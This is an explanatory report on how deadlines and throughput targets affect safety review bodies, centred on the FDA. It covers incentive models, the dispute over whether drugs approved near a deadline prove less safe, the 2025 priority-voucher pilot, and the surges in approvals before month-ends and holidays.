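# How speed and throughput targets change the work of safety review bodies

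## What a speed target is and how it can change a review

A safety review body is an organisation that examines a product, project or system for harm before people may use it or while they are using it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new chemicals, and federal agencies write environmental reviews of projects such as roads and pipelines. Newer organisations test artificial intelligence (AI) models before their developers release them. The patent office only partly fits this definition, because its examiners look for claims that do not deserve a patent and seldom for physical danger, but they also make decisions by searching a file for flaws.

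Safety review bodies all keep somebody waiting, so legislators and managers set speed targets, which reward reviewers for deciding sooner or deciding more cases. A speed target may shorten the queue, but it may also reduce review depth (the amount of searching, testing and deliberation a case receives), and shallower reviews let more mistakes through.

### Kinds of target, and what happens when time runs out

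The most familiar speed target is a *ceiling*, the longest time a reviewer may take. The FDA has six months to review drugs it classes as "priority" and, since 1997, has had ten months for most others. A *time allotment* is the number of hours an employer credits a reviewer with for one case, however long the case took. Patent examiners work under time allotments. A *quota* is the number of cases a reviewer or a whole body should finish in a month or a year. An *informal target* is a goal nobody has formally set, such as clearing the desk before a holiday.

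A *floor*, by contrast, is a minimum time or period of access that the reviewer must get, such as a guarantee that outside testers will have an AI model for a set number of weeks before its release. It belongs with the other targets because it also governs review time, and because a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to give no more than the minimum.

A target date has little effect without a penalty for missing it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines a deadline as the two together, and how the penalty works matters as much as the date. The FDA had to finish nine in ten reviews on time, and a review that was already late could no longer help it reach that figure. Staff therefore had a strong reason to finish reviews in the last weeks before the deadline and much less reason to hurry in the weeks after it.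 The likely result is *bunching*, a cluster of decisions just before the deadline.

The *expiry default* determines what happens if time runs out with no decision. The product may go ahead, the applicant may have to treat silence as a refusal, or the case may stay open. US law has examples of several kinds, mostly from rulemaking, where an agency writes a general regulation instead of judging one product. *Agency Delay* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) describes defaults that lawyers call hammer provisions. A 1984 law on hazardous waste banned certain methods of disposal if the EPA failed to regulate them in time. A 1990 law on food labels made the FDA's draft rules binding if the agency did not issue final rules within 24 months. Many other deadlines have no such default. The Supreme Court has held that a deadline may be meant only to encourage speed, in which case an official who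 misses it keeps the power to act. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, defends this reading on the practical ground that losing the power to do a job would hardly hurt an agency that never wanted to do it.

### Two errors, and which of them people see

A review body can let through something it should have stopped or changed, which is *wrongful clearance*. This harms people who take a dangerous drug or live beside a badly planned plant. The body can also stop or hold up something that should have gone ahead, which is *wrongful refusal or delay*. The developer then loses money, and patients the drug would have helped suffer the greater loss of going without it or waiting longer for it.

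Delay can also hurt the people regulation protects when the safeguard itself is late. Wu cites a federal appeals court ruling that the EPA had unreasonably delayed new standards for lead paint in housing, while the old ones left children at risk.

Critics of the FDA have long argued that reviewers try harder to avoid clearing a bad drug than to avoid withholding a good one, and so will be too slow if left to themselves. The web essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that journalists can find the victims of a bad drug and put them on television, but nobody can name the victims of a good drug withheld. It adds that clearing a bad drug is a self-correcting error, because the harm exposes it, while withholding a good one is not. A 2016 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, makes the same case about "gatekeeper" regulators in general, and notes that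 drug companies rarely protest loudly about a delay because they do not want to antagonise the agency.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that a deadline reverses this. A missed deadline is easy to see, and the penalty comes quickly. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. The harm from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure, and may come to light years later or never. In the last month before the deadline, a reviewer is weighing that harm against the more certain and immediate penalty for being late.

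These two accounts are more compatible than they look. Without a speed target, delays are hard to see, and a cautious body can use them to protect itself. A target makes lateness one of the most visible things about the body. Whether this corrects a bias toward delay or creates one toward haste depends on how slow the reviewers were to begin with and how soon the harm from a bad clearance appears. Reviewers who clear a drug that destroys livers within weeks will face embarrassment much sooner than those who clear a chemical that causes cancer after twenty years.

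*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) models the trade-off mathematically. A regulator watches two streams of evidence about a drug, a steady one about how well it works and an irregular one made up of adverse events. The regulator approves the drug when the running estimate first crosses a threshold, whose height reflects what further waiting would be worth. A bonus for deciding by a set date makes waiting less worthwhile, so the regulator approves on weaker evidence. Reviews get shorter and wrongful clearances rise, possibly exponentially with the size of the bonus. Over a wide range of conditions, review times also become more spread out even as their average falls, so applicants get faster but less predictable decisions. A legislator who sets the bonus will have trouble knowing how much error comes with it. The model is limited to a single decision-maker who never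 bargains with the legislature, and the only error it tracks is wrongful clearance. It shows that the mechanism is logically consistent, but not how large the effect is at any real agency.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Economists have a more general explanation of why a speed target should affect the depth of a review. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Incentive pay then affects how the worker divides their time among tasks, as well as how hard they work. In one of the paper's examples, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on encouraging curiosity and teaching good writing, and more on whatever the test covers.

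For a reviewer the measured task is closing files promptly and the unmeasured one is looking hard at what is in them. Let B₁ be the value to the public of a little more effort on speed, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on depth. Let k be the amount of effort on depth that the reviewer gives up for each unit of effort added to speed. If the employer can measure speed exactly and depth not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on speed, a, reduces to:

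a = B₁ − k × B₂

The employer should reward speed for its value minus the value of the depth it displaces. When depth is very valuable, or when speed and depth compete closely for the same hours, the right reward shrinks towards zero and can become a penalty, even though speed is still valuable.

Holmstrom and Milgrom applied the idea to deadlines. They asked why homeowners' remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Their answer is that commercial work is standardised enough for clients to specify and check its quality, which homeowners cannot do. They prove that if workmanship is indispensable but unmeasured, and draws on the same pool of effort as punctuality, the best contract pays a flat fee. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would pull all of the contractor's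 attention away from workmanship.

That extreme result depends on the strong assumption that an hour of one task is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. A milder version holds without it: the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding another that competes with it. People can still work under a flat wage, because the model allows for people who like their work up to a point, which seems a fair description of many scientists in review bodies.

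The argument depends on k being positive, which it sometimes isn't, because the review may have slack. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a dean who forbids professors to spend more than thirty minutes grading a term paper. The rule changes nothing if professors had been spending fifteen minutes, but students should expect less feedback if they had been spending an hour. Similarly, a time limit that removes only the weeks a file spent waiting does not make the review less thorough.

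Work on one task may also make the other easier, in which case k is negative. For example, a standard application format can save a reviewer days and make a missing study easier to spot. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a larger reward for speed than speed alone would justify.

An employer can also divide the work differently. The same model implies that easily measured tasks should go to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A review body could hold its intake desk to a strict timetable and set none for its toxicologists. But much of the time in a review goes into the toxicology, which the timetable would not cover.

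### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One file in ten has a hidden defect. Reviewers who spend t hours on a defective file find the defect with probability 1 − exp(−0.1t), so each hour raises the probability by less than the one before. The review body has 2,000 reviewer hours and 200 files in its queue.

At 20 hours a file, the reviewers cover 100 files. Ten of these have defects, and the reviewers miss about 1.4 of those. At 10 hours a file, they cover all 200 files, of which twenty have defects, and they miss about 7.4, more than five times as many.

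A manager who counts only closed files will choose 10 hours, while one who counts only missed defects will choose 20, or even 200. A better choice requires a penalty for both missed defects and unfinished files. Suppose that the penalty is 50 units for each missed defect and 1, 2 or 5 units for each file still waiting at the end.

| Cost of each waiting file | Total cost at 10 hours a file | Total cost at 20 hours | Total cost at 30 hours |
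|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 168 | 150 |
| 2 | 368 | 268 | 283 |
| 5 | 368 | 568 | 683 |

The cheapest choice moves from 30 hours to 20 and then to 10 as waiting becomes more expensive. More generally, if M is the cost of a missed defect and W the cost of a waiting file, and the queue is too long to clear, the best time per file solves

exp(0.1t) / (1 + 0.1t) = 0.1 × M / W

The left side grows with t, so reviews should be longer when defects do more harm and shorter when waiting does more harm. If M is no more than ten times W, the equation has no positive solution, and the body should keep cutting review time until the queue is gone, as in the table's last row. The equation does not include the number of reviewer hours, so extra staff should first be used to shorten the queue, and to read each file for longer only once the queue is gone.

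These sums apply only if nobody may use a product while its file waits. If the products are already on sale, or the expiry default clears whatever the reviewers have not reached, the hundred products with unread files at 20 hours a file add ten defects to the 1.4 that reviewers missed, for a total of 11.4. At 10 hours a file, the total is still 7.4. Faster review therefore lets fewer defects through in this case, although it let more through when products had to wait, so it makes little sense to judge a ceiling without considering what happens when it expires.

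The example leaves out false alarms. Hurried reviewers may also refuse things they should have cleared, and Carpenter and colleagues note that time pressure could in theory raise both kinds of error.

### Why legislators set deadlines

Legislatures write fixed dates into law even though the best review time is hard to estimate. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) treat these dates as a means of control that Congress uses when others are unavailable. Congress hands a matter to an agency because the agency knows more about it, and detailed instructions about the content of decisions would waste that knowledge. Congress can still control how the agency decides and when.

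Timing rules are also useful because courts can enforce them. Gersen and O'Connell point out that a judge can rarely dictate what an idle agency decides, but can order it to decide by a certain day. If the statute sets no date, the agency need only act within a "reasonable time", and most courts then weigh the length of the delay against the agency's other priorities and usually defer to the agency. A complaint about delay is much easier to prove when the agency has missed a statutory date. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Posner and Gersen (2007) defend timing rules more broadly, as a way to narrow the gap between what the public wants and what its representatives do, and to correct faults in deliberation.

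Wu suggests that Congress sometimes sets short deadlines for political convenience. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, called for more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023, agencies had written 224 of them.

Deadlines have sped up rulemaking only modestly. About 8 per cent of the rulemakings that Gersen and O'Connell studied had a statutory deadline, and a deadline brought the rule forward by around 100 days on average. Agencies that had a completion date finished on average 386 days after it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had been late with 256 of 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act. According to Mastrodimos (2023), federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Farber (2017), in *Racing the clock*, calls the case for deadlines "uneasy" because they bring small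 gains in speed and some risk to quality.

These figures may not apply to drugs or chemicals. Writing a regulation commonly takes one to two years and involves public comment and several rounds of drafting, and a deadline may have a much stronger effect on the review of a single application. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (2024) reports little systematic study across agencies of how to speed up decisions on individual cases while preserving their quality.

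Deadlines also affect work that has no deadline, because agencies have limited resources and a date for one task takes staff from another. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under deadline made more use of interim final rules, which skip the usual step of inviting public comment first. Hammer provisions seem to work better than plain deadlines at getting agencies to act, but they also show the drawbacks of deadlines most clearly. The Congressional Research Service describes a case study in which the agency moved quickly but neglected other duties, passed decisions down to lower-level staff and arguably left itself too little time to resolve some scientific issues.

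## Drug approval deadlines at the US Food and Drug Administration

In the 1980s a drug company typically waited more than two years for the FDA to decide on a new medicine. Companies and patients' organisations, especially those of people with AIDS, resented the wait. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay the FDA to review their drugs and the FDA promises to decide by a certain date. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether these deadlines make new drugs less safe.

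### The bargain of 1992

The application fee for companies was $100,000 in 1993 and about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. At that time companies also paid yearly fees on their factories and on drugs already on sale. In return, the FDA promised to meet its deadlines for 90 per cent of applications. Priority drugs, which either treat conditions with no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing treatments, have a six-month deadline. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months until the 1997 renewal of the Act cut it to ten. Since 2012 the review period for a wholly new drug has started only after a 60-day check of the application, so a ten-month deadline now falls about a year after submission.

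Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the FDA must defend its record of meeting deadlines when it asks for the money that pays its reviewers.

The FDA promises to act on an application by the deadline, and it can do so without approving the drug. Reviewers who find the evidence inadequate can send what the agency now calls a complete response letter, which lists the faults and often asks for more work. Such refusals are common. Of about 300 new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012, the FDA approved half at the first attempt and nearly three quarters in the end. For drugs approved on a later attempt, the median time from first refusal to approval was 435 days.

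Reviewers who run short of time can therefore make two kinds of error. They can approve a drug with a question still open, or they can refuse it over a question that a few more weeks would have answered, and patients may then wait another year. Nearly all the research is about the first error. Carpenter and colleagues left refused drugs out of their data, partly because the FDA does not consistently release information about them, and partly because a refusal just before the deadline often hands the work back to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation. The second reason is a fair one for treating refusals separately, but it also suggests that a hurried reviewer would find refusal tempting. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA appears to have paused its publication of refusal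 letters, which may make this harder for outsiders to check.

### Drugs that won approval just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied 313 new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. They found that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before the deadline. Of the 97 drugs the FDA approved in those two months, seven (7.2 per cent) later left the market for safety reasons, compared with four (1.9 per cent) of the 216 it approved at other times.

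In a regression analysis, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. These drugs also more often received new black-box warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and their manufacturers more often stopped selling one of their dosage forms.

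The comparison is based on only eleven withdrawals. On the raw counts, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100. If one of the seven drugs belonged in the other group, that figure would be about 10 in 100, and the difference would not be statistically significant by most journals' standards. A few wrong dates could therefore change the result, and the argument that followed was partly about errors in the data.

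Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn also found no link between the total length of a review and later safety problems. If speed itself caused these problems, drugs with short reviews should have had more of them than drugs with long reviews, wherever the deadline fell. Instead, the problems were concentrated among drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline. A review that ends in the seventh month because the reviewers have no more questions does not seem to carry the extra risk of one that ends in the twelfth because time is up.

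A weakness in this inference is that the length of a review depends on how difficult the drug was to assess as well as how thoroughly reviewers examined it. Simple, safe drugs may get through quickly while worrying ones take longer. If the longer scrutiny makes the worrying drugs safer, the two effects could cancel out, and review time would look unrelated to safety even though thoroughness mattered. The finding is evidence against the idea that every month saved reduces safety, but it does not show that reviews can be shortened without any loss of safety.

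### The dispute over the data

The FDA replied within a day. In March 2008 Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency had tried to reproduce the numbers and could not. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, told an industry conference that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, and called the gap between the two sets of data "considerable".

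The researchers had placed only 31 per cent of their drugs in the last two months before the deadline. One possible explanation for the gap between this figure and the FDA's is that an application gets a new deadline when a company resubmits it after a refusal. The FDA would count a drug approved just before its second deadline as on time, but the same drug is long past its deadline if one counts from the first submission. If this accounts for much of the gap, the researchers' comparison group contained many drugs that the FDA had reviewed twice. Such drugs might well be safer, but the difference would then reflect the value of a second review as much as the danger of a deadline.

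Clark Nardinelli and other FDA staff objected to the study in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it. In July 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn issued revised figures but maintained their finding. Meanwhile, the FDA had independently loosened the deadlines a little by authorising managers to miss one if necessary.

In the larger study by Carpenter and colleagues, published in 2012, the evidence on timing covers 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and is hard to dispute. Among priority drugs still under review, the estimated monthly rate of approval rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, the month of the deadline, then dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the Act, the rate was lower in the sixth month than in the months around it. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months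 and in month 10 when the deadline was 10 months, although the drop in the months after the 10-month deadline was too small to be statistically significant.

The same estimates show a second, smaller rise three months after each deadline. This fits a rule that extends the deadline by three months when a company submits major new information late in the review. It also points to a flaw in the safety comparison. Carpenter and colleagues seem to have classed drugs by the original deadline. If so, a drug that reviewers rushed to approve by an extended deadline would count as approved "at other times". If rushing does harm, this would make the estimated effect too small.

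The safety comparison used 337 drugs from the years after 1992. The model adjusted for the disease each drug treats, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. The table compares the estimates with those of 2008. The intervals for 2012 are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio in 2008 (95% interval) | Odds ratio in 2012 (95% interval) |
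|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| End of sales of a dosage form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

Near-deadline drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The result for dosage forms weakened, which may not matter much, since companies often drop a dosage form because of low sales. The withdrawal estimate is as imprecise as before. The second study is only partly an independent test of the first because it includes many of the same drugs. When the authors matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs from other times, the size of the effect varied with the method, but they never found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

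Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last weeks of a review, when the FDA and the company settle the wording of the label, which tells doctors who should not take the drug and what to watch for. In 2003 the health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff, and some complained that they had too little time to debate applications and had to rush to finish labels at the end. Staff and inspectors worried that deadlines made it harder to consult advisory committees, the panels of outside experts who discuss difficult drugs in public.

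Those committees discussed the label at all 26 of the 2008 meetings on new drugs that Carpenter and colleagues examined, and only two of the discussions were cursory. Among drugs that the FDA approved between 1986 and 2006, those under a deadline were significantly less likely to have gone before a committee than those without one. However, this compares different eras, and many other things changed at the FDA in those twenty years that may explain the difference. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also seemed to get fewer committee reviews than other drugs, but this was significant in only one of two models.

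If deadline pressure mainly affects the label, some of these errors are milder than the word "withdrawal" suggests. The FDA may have been right to approve the drug but given it inadequate warnings. A few more weeks on the label might have prevented the mistake without delaying the earlier stages of the review.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli were still not persuaded. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that the 2012 data contain several clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables (features of a drug that could affect both when it is approved and how safe it later proves). With cleaned data and extra controls, they find that the relationship is neither robust nor statistically significant.

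This objection is serious, especially the part about errors, because the finding rests on so few withdrawals. The part about controls is harder to judge. Controlling for a drug's characteristics when it arrived at the FDA makes the comparison fairer, but controlling for events during the review, such as the number of rounds, can hide a real effect because the deadline may act through them. If a large but imprecise estimate loses its statistical significance, the effect is uncertain but has not been shown to be zero.

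### Later studies

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these products, 32 per cent had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new black-box warning or an FDA safety communication. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of events of the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

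That estimate is smaller than Carpenter's and much more precise, mainly because warnings are far more common than withdrawals. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The study therefore supports the idea that something goes wrong near the deadline, but it provides little evidence on whether the FDA is then approving drugs it should refuse.

Downing and colleagues also found that products with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. This is probably because applications that raise few doubts are reviewed quickly, rather than because hurrying makes drugs safer. The result is consistent with the 2008 finding that speed alone does not make a review dangerous. Downing and colleagues were cautious about their findings and, as Fricker notes in her report for the cancer news service ecancer, called for more research on both rapid and near-deadline approval.

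Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), a group of FDA staff, reached a different answer in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They studied 219 drugs from the agency's database, all submitted after November 1997 and on sale before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither the size of the clinical trials nor the timing of the approval predicted these events. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical product regulation, describes the timing measure as how close the approval was to the FDA's goal date.

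The FDA group's data should be cleaner than anything outsiders can assemble, but the sample is too small to establish whether approval near the deadline makes later safety problems more likely. Suppose that a third of the drugs were approved near the deadline and that this doubled their risk of withdrawal. With 11 withdrawals among 219 drugs, a simple comparison would detect the doubling only about one time in five. It would detect a doubled risk of black-box warnings about half the time. The two 2017 studies also counted different things, since the FDA group left out biologics and safety communications. The FDA group could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one Downing and colleagues report.

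Schick, Miller and colleagues conclude more broadly that reviewers cannot foresee these later safety problems from the data they have, and so might not be able to avoid them. If so, longer reviews would not help. But the study tested only features that are easy to quantify. Reviewers also read case reports, question the company's explanations and argue with colleagues, and a deadline is most likely to reduce the time for this work.

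The group found that priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new black-box warning later. Priority drugs are often the first of their kind and go to very sick patients, so one would expect more unexpected safety problems from them under any timetable. The higher rate therefore does not by itself show that six months is too short, as critics of fast review could argue.

### Whether harder cases drift to the deadline

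The main doubt about all the studies that find an effect is that drugs were not randomly assigned to approval near the deadline. Reviewers may finish simple drugs early and take until the deadline on difficult ones. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more safety problems later because they were riskier from the start, and moving or abolishing the deadline would not prevent those problems.

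Several findings count against the explanation that near-deadline drugs did worse only because they were harder to review. Drugs whose reviews overran the deadline presumably include the hardest cases, yet they are in the comparison group, which did better. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA approved at a similar stage of review before 1992, when no deadline applied, and got similar results. Finally, hard cases should go before an advisory committee more often than easy ones, but near-deadline drugs seem, if anything, to have gone less often.

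This evidence is not decisive. Drugs with overlong reviews have often been through a second round of review with new data, which could explain their better record. Drugs from the 1980s differ from later ones in ways that matching cannot fully capture, and the committee result is statistically weak. The regressions can control for the disease and the priority status, but not for a reviewer's concerns about a drug, such as unease about a liver test.

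The 1997 change offers a sharper test. When Congress cut the limit for standard drugs from 12 months to ten, the cluster of approvals moved with it. If the deadline causes the safety problems, the extra risk should also have moved from month 12 to month 10, whereas there is no particular reason to expect that shift that year if difficulty causes them. There were so few withdrawals on each side of the change that the test would probably have to rely on warnings and alerts. Approvals also cluster before month-ends and holidays, which are unrelated to a drug's risk.

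On balance, the evidence suggests that the deadline has some effect on warnings and labels. Two teams using different outcome measures found one, and the main negative study was too small to rule it out. An effect on withdrawals is much less certain. The researchers who find a deadline effect have not yet accounted for how difficult each drug looked when the FDA received it, and the FDA's economists have not explained why an outside team with newer data found the same pattern as Carpenter.

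### What the faster reviews were worth

The Act sped up drug reviews, as its supporters had wanted. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products from 1980 to 2022, gives a median review time of 26.6 months before the Act and 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012. The FDA also became faster than its foreign counterparts. Between 2001 and 2010 its median review took 322 days, against 366 at the European Medicines Agency, according to an earlier study by Downing, as reported by the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network. American patients had once waited for drugs that Europeans could already buy. In the 1980s only 2 or 3 per cent of new drugs reached the market first in the United States, but by 1998 the share was 60 per cent.

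Much of the gain in approval speed came from hiring. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. In Carpenter and colleagues' model of approval times, each extra employee is associated with a monthly approval rate about 0.1 per cent higher, which compounds to a rate about 2.7 times as high for every thousand extra employees. Extra staff can shorten a review without making it less thorough. The deadline and the extra money arrived together, so their effects can't be separated exactly, but the deadline doesn't account for the whole gain.

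Philipson, Berndt and co-authors (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to companies and consumers combined, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the Act and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, which they called an extreme upper bound. The lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times that figure.

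This is the best argument for the Act, and a serious challenge to people who worry about near-deadline approvals. Even Carpenter and colleagues allow that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. But the estimate leaves out the harm from drugs that stayed on sale and received a warning years late, where the evidence of a deadline effect is strongest. It also compares the Act with no Act, while a legislator deciding how strict to make the deadline needs to compare a hard deadline with a softer one, given the same fees and staff.

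The harm is hard to count. Carpenter and colleagues found that each safety withdrawal between 1996 and 2006 was associated with about 30,000 additional reports to the FDA of adverse events linked to a death, and about 161,000 linked to a hospital stay. Doctors and manufacturers file these reports when they suspect a drug caused harm, and most adverse events go unreported. The researchers therefore treat the numbers as a sign that withdrawals reflect real suffering, but do not attribute any particular share of it to the deadlines.

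Researchers have also compared drugs from before and after 1992, with conflicting results. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, including an FDA economist, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. Cassie Frank, a physician at Cambridge Health Alliance, and colleagues found that 26.7 per cent of the later drugs received such a warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 per cent of the earlier ones. PNHP, a doctors' campaign group that reprinted a report of Frank's study, adds that half of all black-box warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years. Comparisons like these reflect everything that changed about drugs and their regulation over the period, so they are weak evidence of the deadline's effect.

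### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, launched a pilot scheme of "national priority vouchers" that promised to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Drugs qualified by serving at least one of five national priorities, including public health crises, affordability and domestic manufacturing. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation of the scheme. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual.

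The FDA probably saved some of that time without reviewing the drugs less thoroughly. The formal standards for approval stayed the same. Voucher holders could submit their data in instalments and had more contact with staff before the formal application, so part of the review took place before the FDA started counting the review time. The drugs also differed greatly in how much work they needed. One was a higher dose of Wegovy, a weight-loss drug already on sale, while another was the first gene therapy for inherited deafness.

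Even so, two months gives reviewers little time to deal with unexpected problems. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a RAPS report from a conference in Philadelphia. The scheme also changed who made the recommendations. Review teams passed theirs to a council, which discussed them with senior officials, although the relevant FDA centre kept the final decision. Critics suspected that the scheme favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices.

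Drug companies also have doubts about the pilot. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that industry groups want to know more about how it works and how the FDA plans to make it permanent. As of November 2026, the pilot looks unlikely to become permanent. Makary left in May, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters's sources say the agency has shelved the pilot, but the health department insists it is continuing. Career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in it.

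It is far too early to know whether the voucher drugs are less safe, and the pilot may never show it. At the rate Downing and colleagues found, about four of 12 new drugs would have a safety event in the decade or so after approval. If hurried review doubled that rate, the FDA might see eight, and most of the evidence would arrive in the 2030s.

The ordinary deadlines have become harder to meet. The FDA lost many people to layoffs and early retirement in 2025. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports more than a thousand vacancies in November 2026 and no confirmed commissioner. When reviewers leave and the deadlines stay fixed, each remaining reviewer has more files to finish in the same ten months, which has much the same effect as shortening the deadlines. Vouchers make this worse if they draw experienced staff away from other drugs.

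The current fee agreement expires at the end of September 2027. The FDA opened the renewal with a public meeting in July 2025, and it must send its recommendations to Congress by mid-January 2027. By then Democrats will control both chambers. The FDA negotiates the review goals with the drug industry before Congress votes on the fees, so the companies waiting for decisions have a say in how long reviewers may take.

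## Drug approvals before month-ends and holidays

Drug reviewers seem to hurry before certain dates even when they have no official deadline, so removing official deadlines might not stop them from rushing. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays, and that these drugs have more reports of harm. The evidence is strong for the surges but much weaker for the harm.

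### The December surge

The American data cover 3,312 applications that the FDA approved between January 1980 and September 2016. A commercial database supplied another 4,871 approvals, up to June 2014, from the European Union and some of its member states, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea.

If approvals were spread evenly, each month would have about 8.3 per cent of the year's total. December had 15 per cent in the United States, 21 per cent elsewhere and 18.6 per cent overall. In the United States, the last ten days of a month had 45.5 per cent more approvals than other ten-day periods. Elsewhere, they had 50.5 per cent more.

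Holidays provide a check because countries celebrate different ones. In the week before Thanksgiving, the FDA approved roughly 50% more drugs than in an ordinary week outside December, while regulators abroad approved slightly fewer than usual. In the week before Lunar New Year, approvals rose in the Asian countries and fell elsewhere. The rise in the Asian countries was only borderline statistically significant, perhaps partly because the group includes Japan, which has celebrated New Year on 1 January since 1873.

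Official targets do not explain these patterns well. The target for a standard review is about 300 days in the United States, 210 in the European Union and 360 in Japan. Applications arrive all year, so their due dates should fall all year too. Cohen and colleagues found no agency with an official yearly quota. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so staff trying to meet a budget figure would be expected to hurry then.

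The foreign approval dates are less reliable than the American ones. Outside the United States, the approval date is the day the database first lists the drug as registered or launched, and companies choose when to launch. Some of the December surge abroad may therefore reflect companies' marketing decisions.

The surge may also be confined to new drugs. Daizadeh (2020), in *United States FDA drug approvals are persistent and polycyclic*, found no seasonal pattern in monthly approvals by the FDA's drug centre from 1939 to 2019. That series contains 181,157 approvals, including generics and changes to existing products, so a surge among a few thousand new drug applications could easily go undetected.

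### Whether these drugs did more harm

Cohen and colleagues measured harm by counting adverse-event reports, comparing drugs for the same disease that were approved in the same year. In the United States, drugs approved in December had about 23 per cent more reports than the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. In the European Union, they had 18 per cent more, which clearly meets that standard.

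For American drugs they could also count deaths and adjust for the number of prescriptions. The table converts their estimates into approximate percentages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| When the FDA approved the drug | Extra reports of all kinds | Extra reports of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| December | 41% (21 to 65) | 24% (7 to 43) |
| Last ten days of a month | 19% (7 to 33) | 9% (−1 to 21) |
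| Week before Thanksgiving | 223% (143 to 329) | 226% (147 to 331) |
| Week before Lunar New Year | 34% (−18 to 117) | 67% (10 to 154) |

The last two rows give reason for caution. It seems unlikely that hurrying to leave for a long weekend triples the deaths from a drug. The FDA approved only about 90 drugs in those Thanksgiving weeks over 36 years, and a few very widely used ones could produce the result. The Lunar New Year row was included as a check, because FDA reviewers have no reason to rush before that holiday and no increase was expected. Cohen and colleagues present the check as successful, and there is no clear increase in reports of all kinds. But deaths and serious events show similar increases, and both are statistically significant. If the method finds extra deaths where there was no rush, some of the extra deaths in December may also have another cause.

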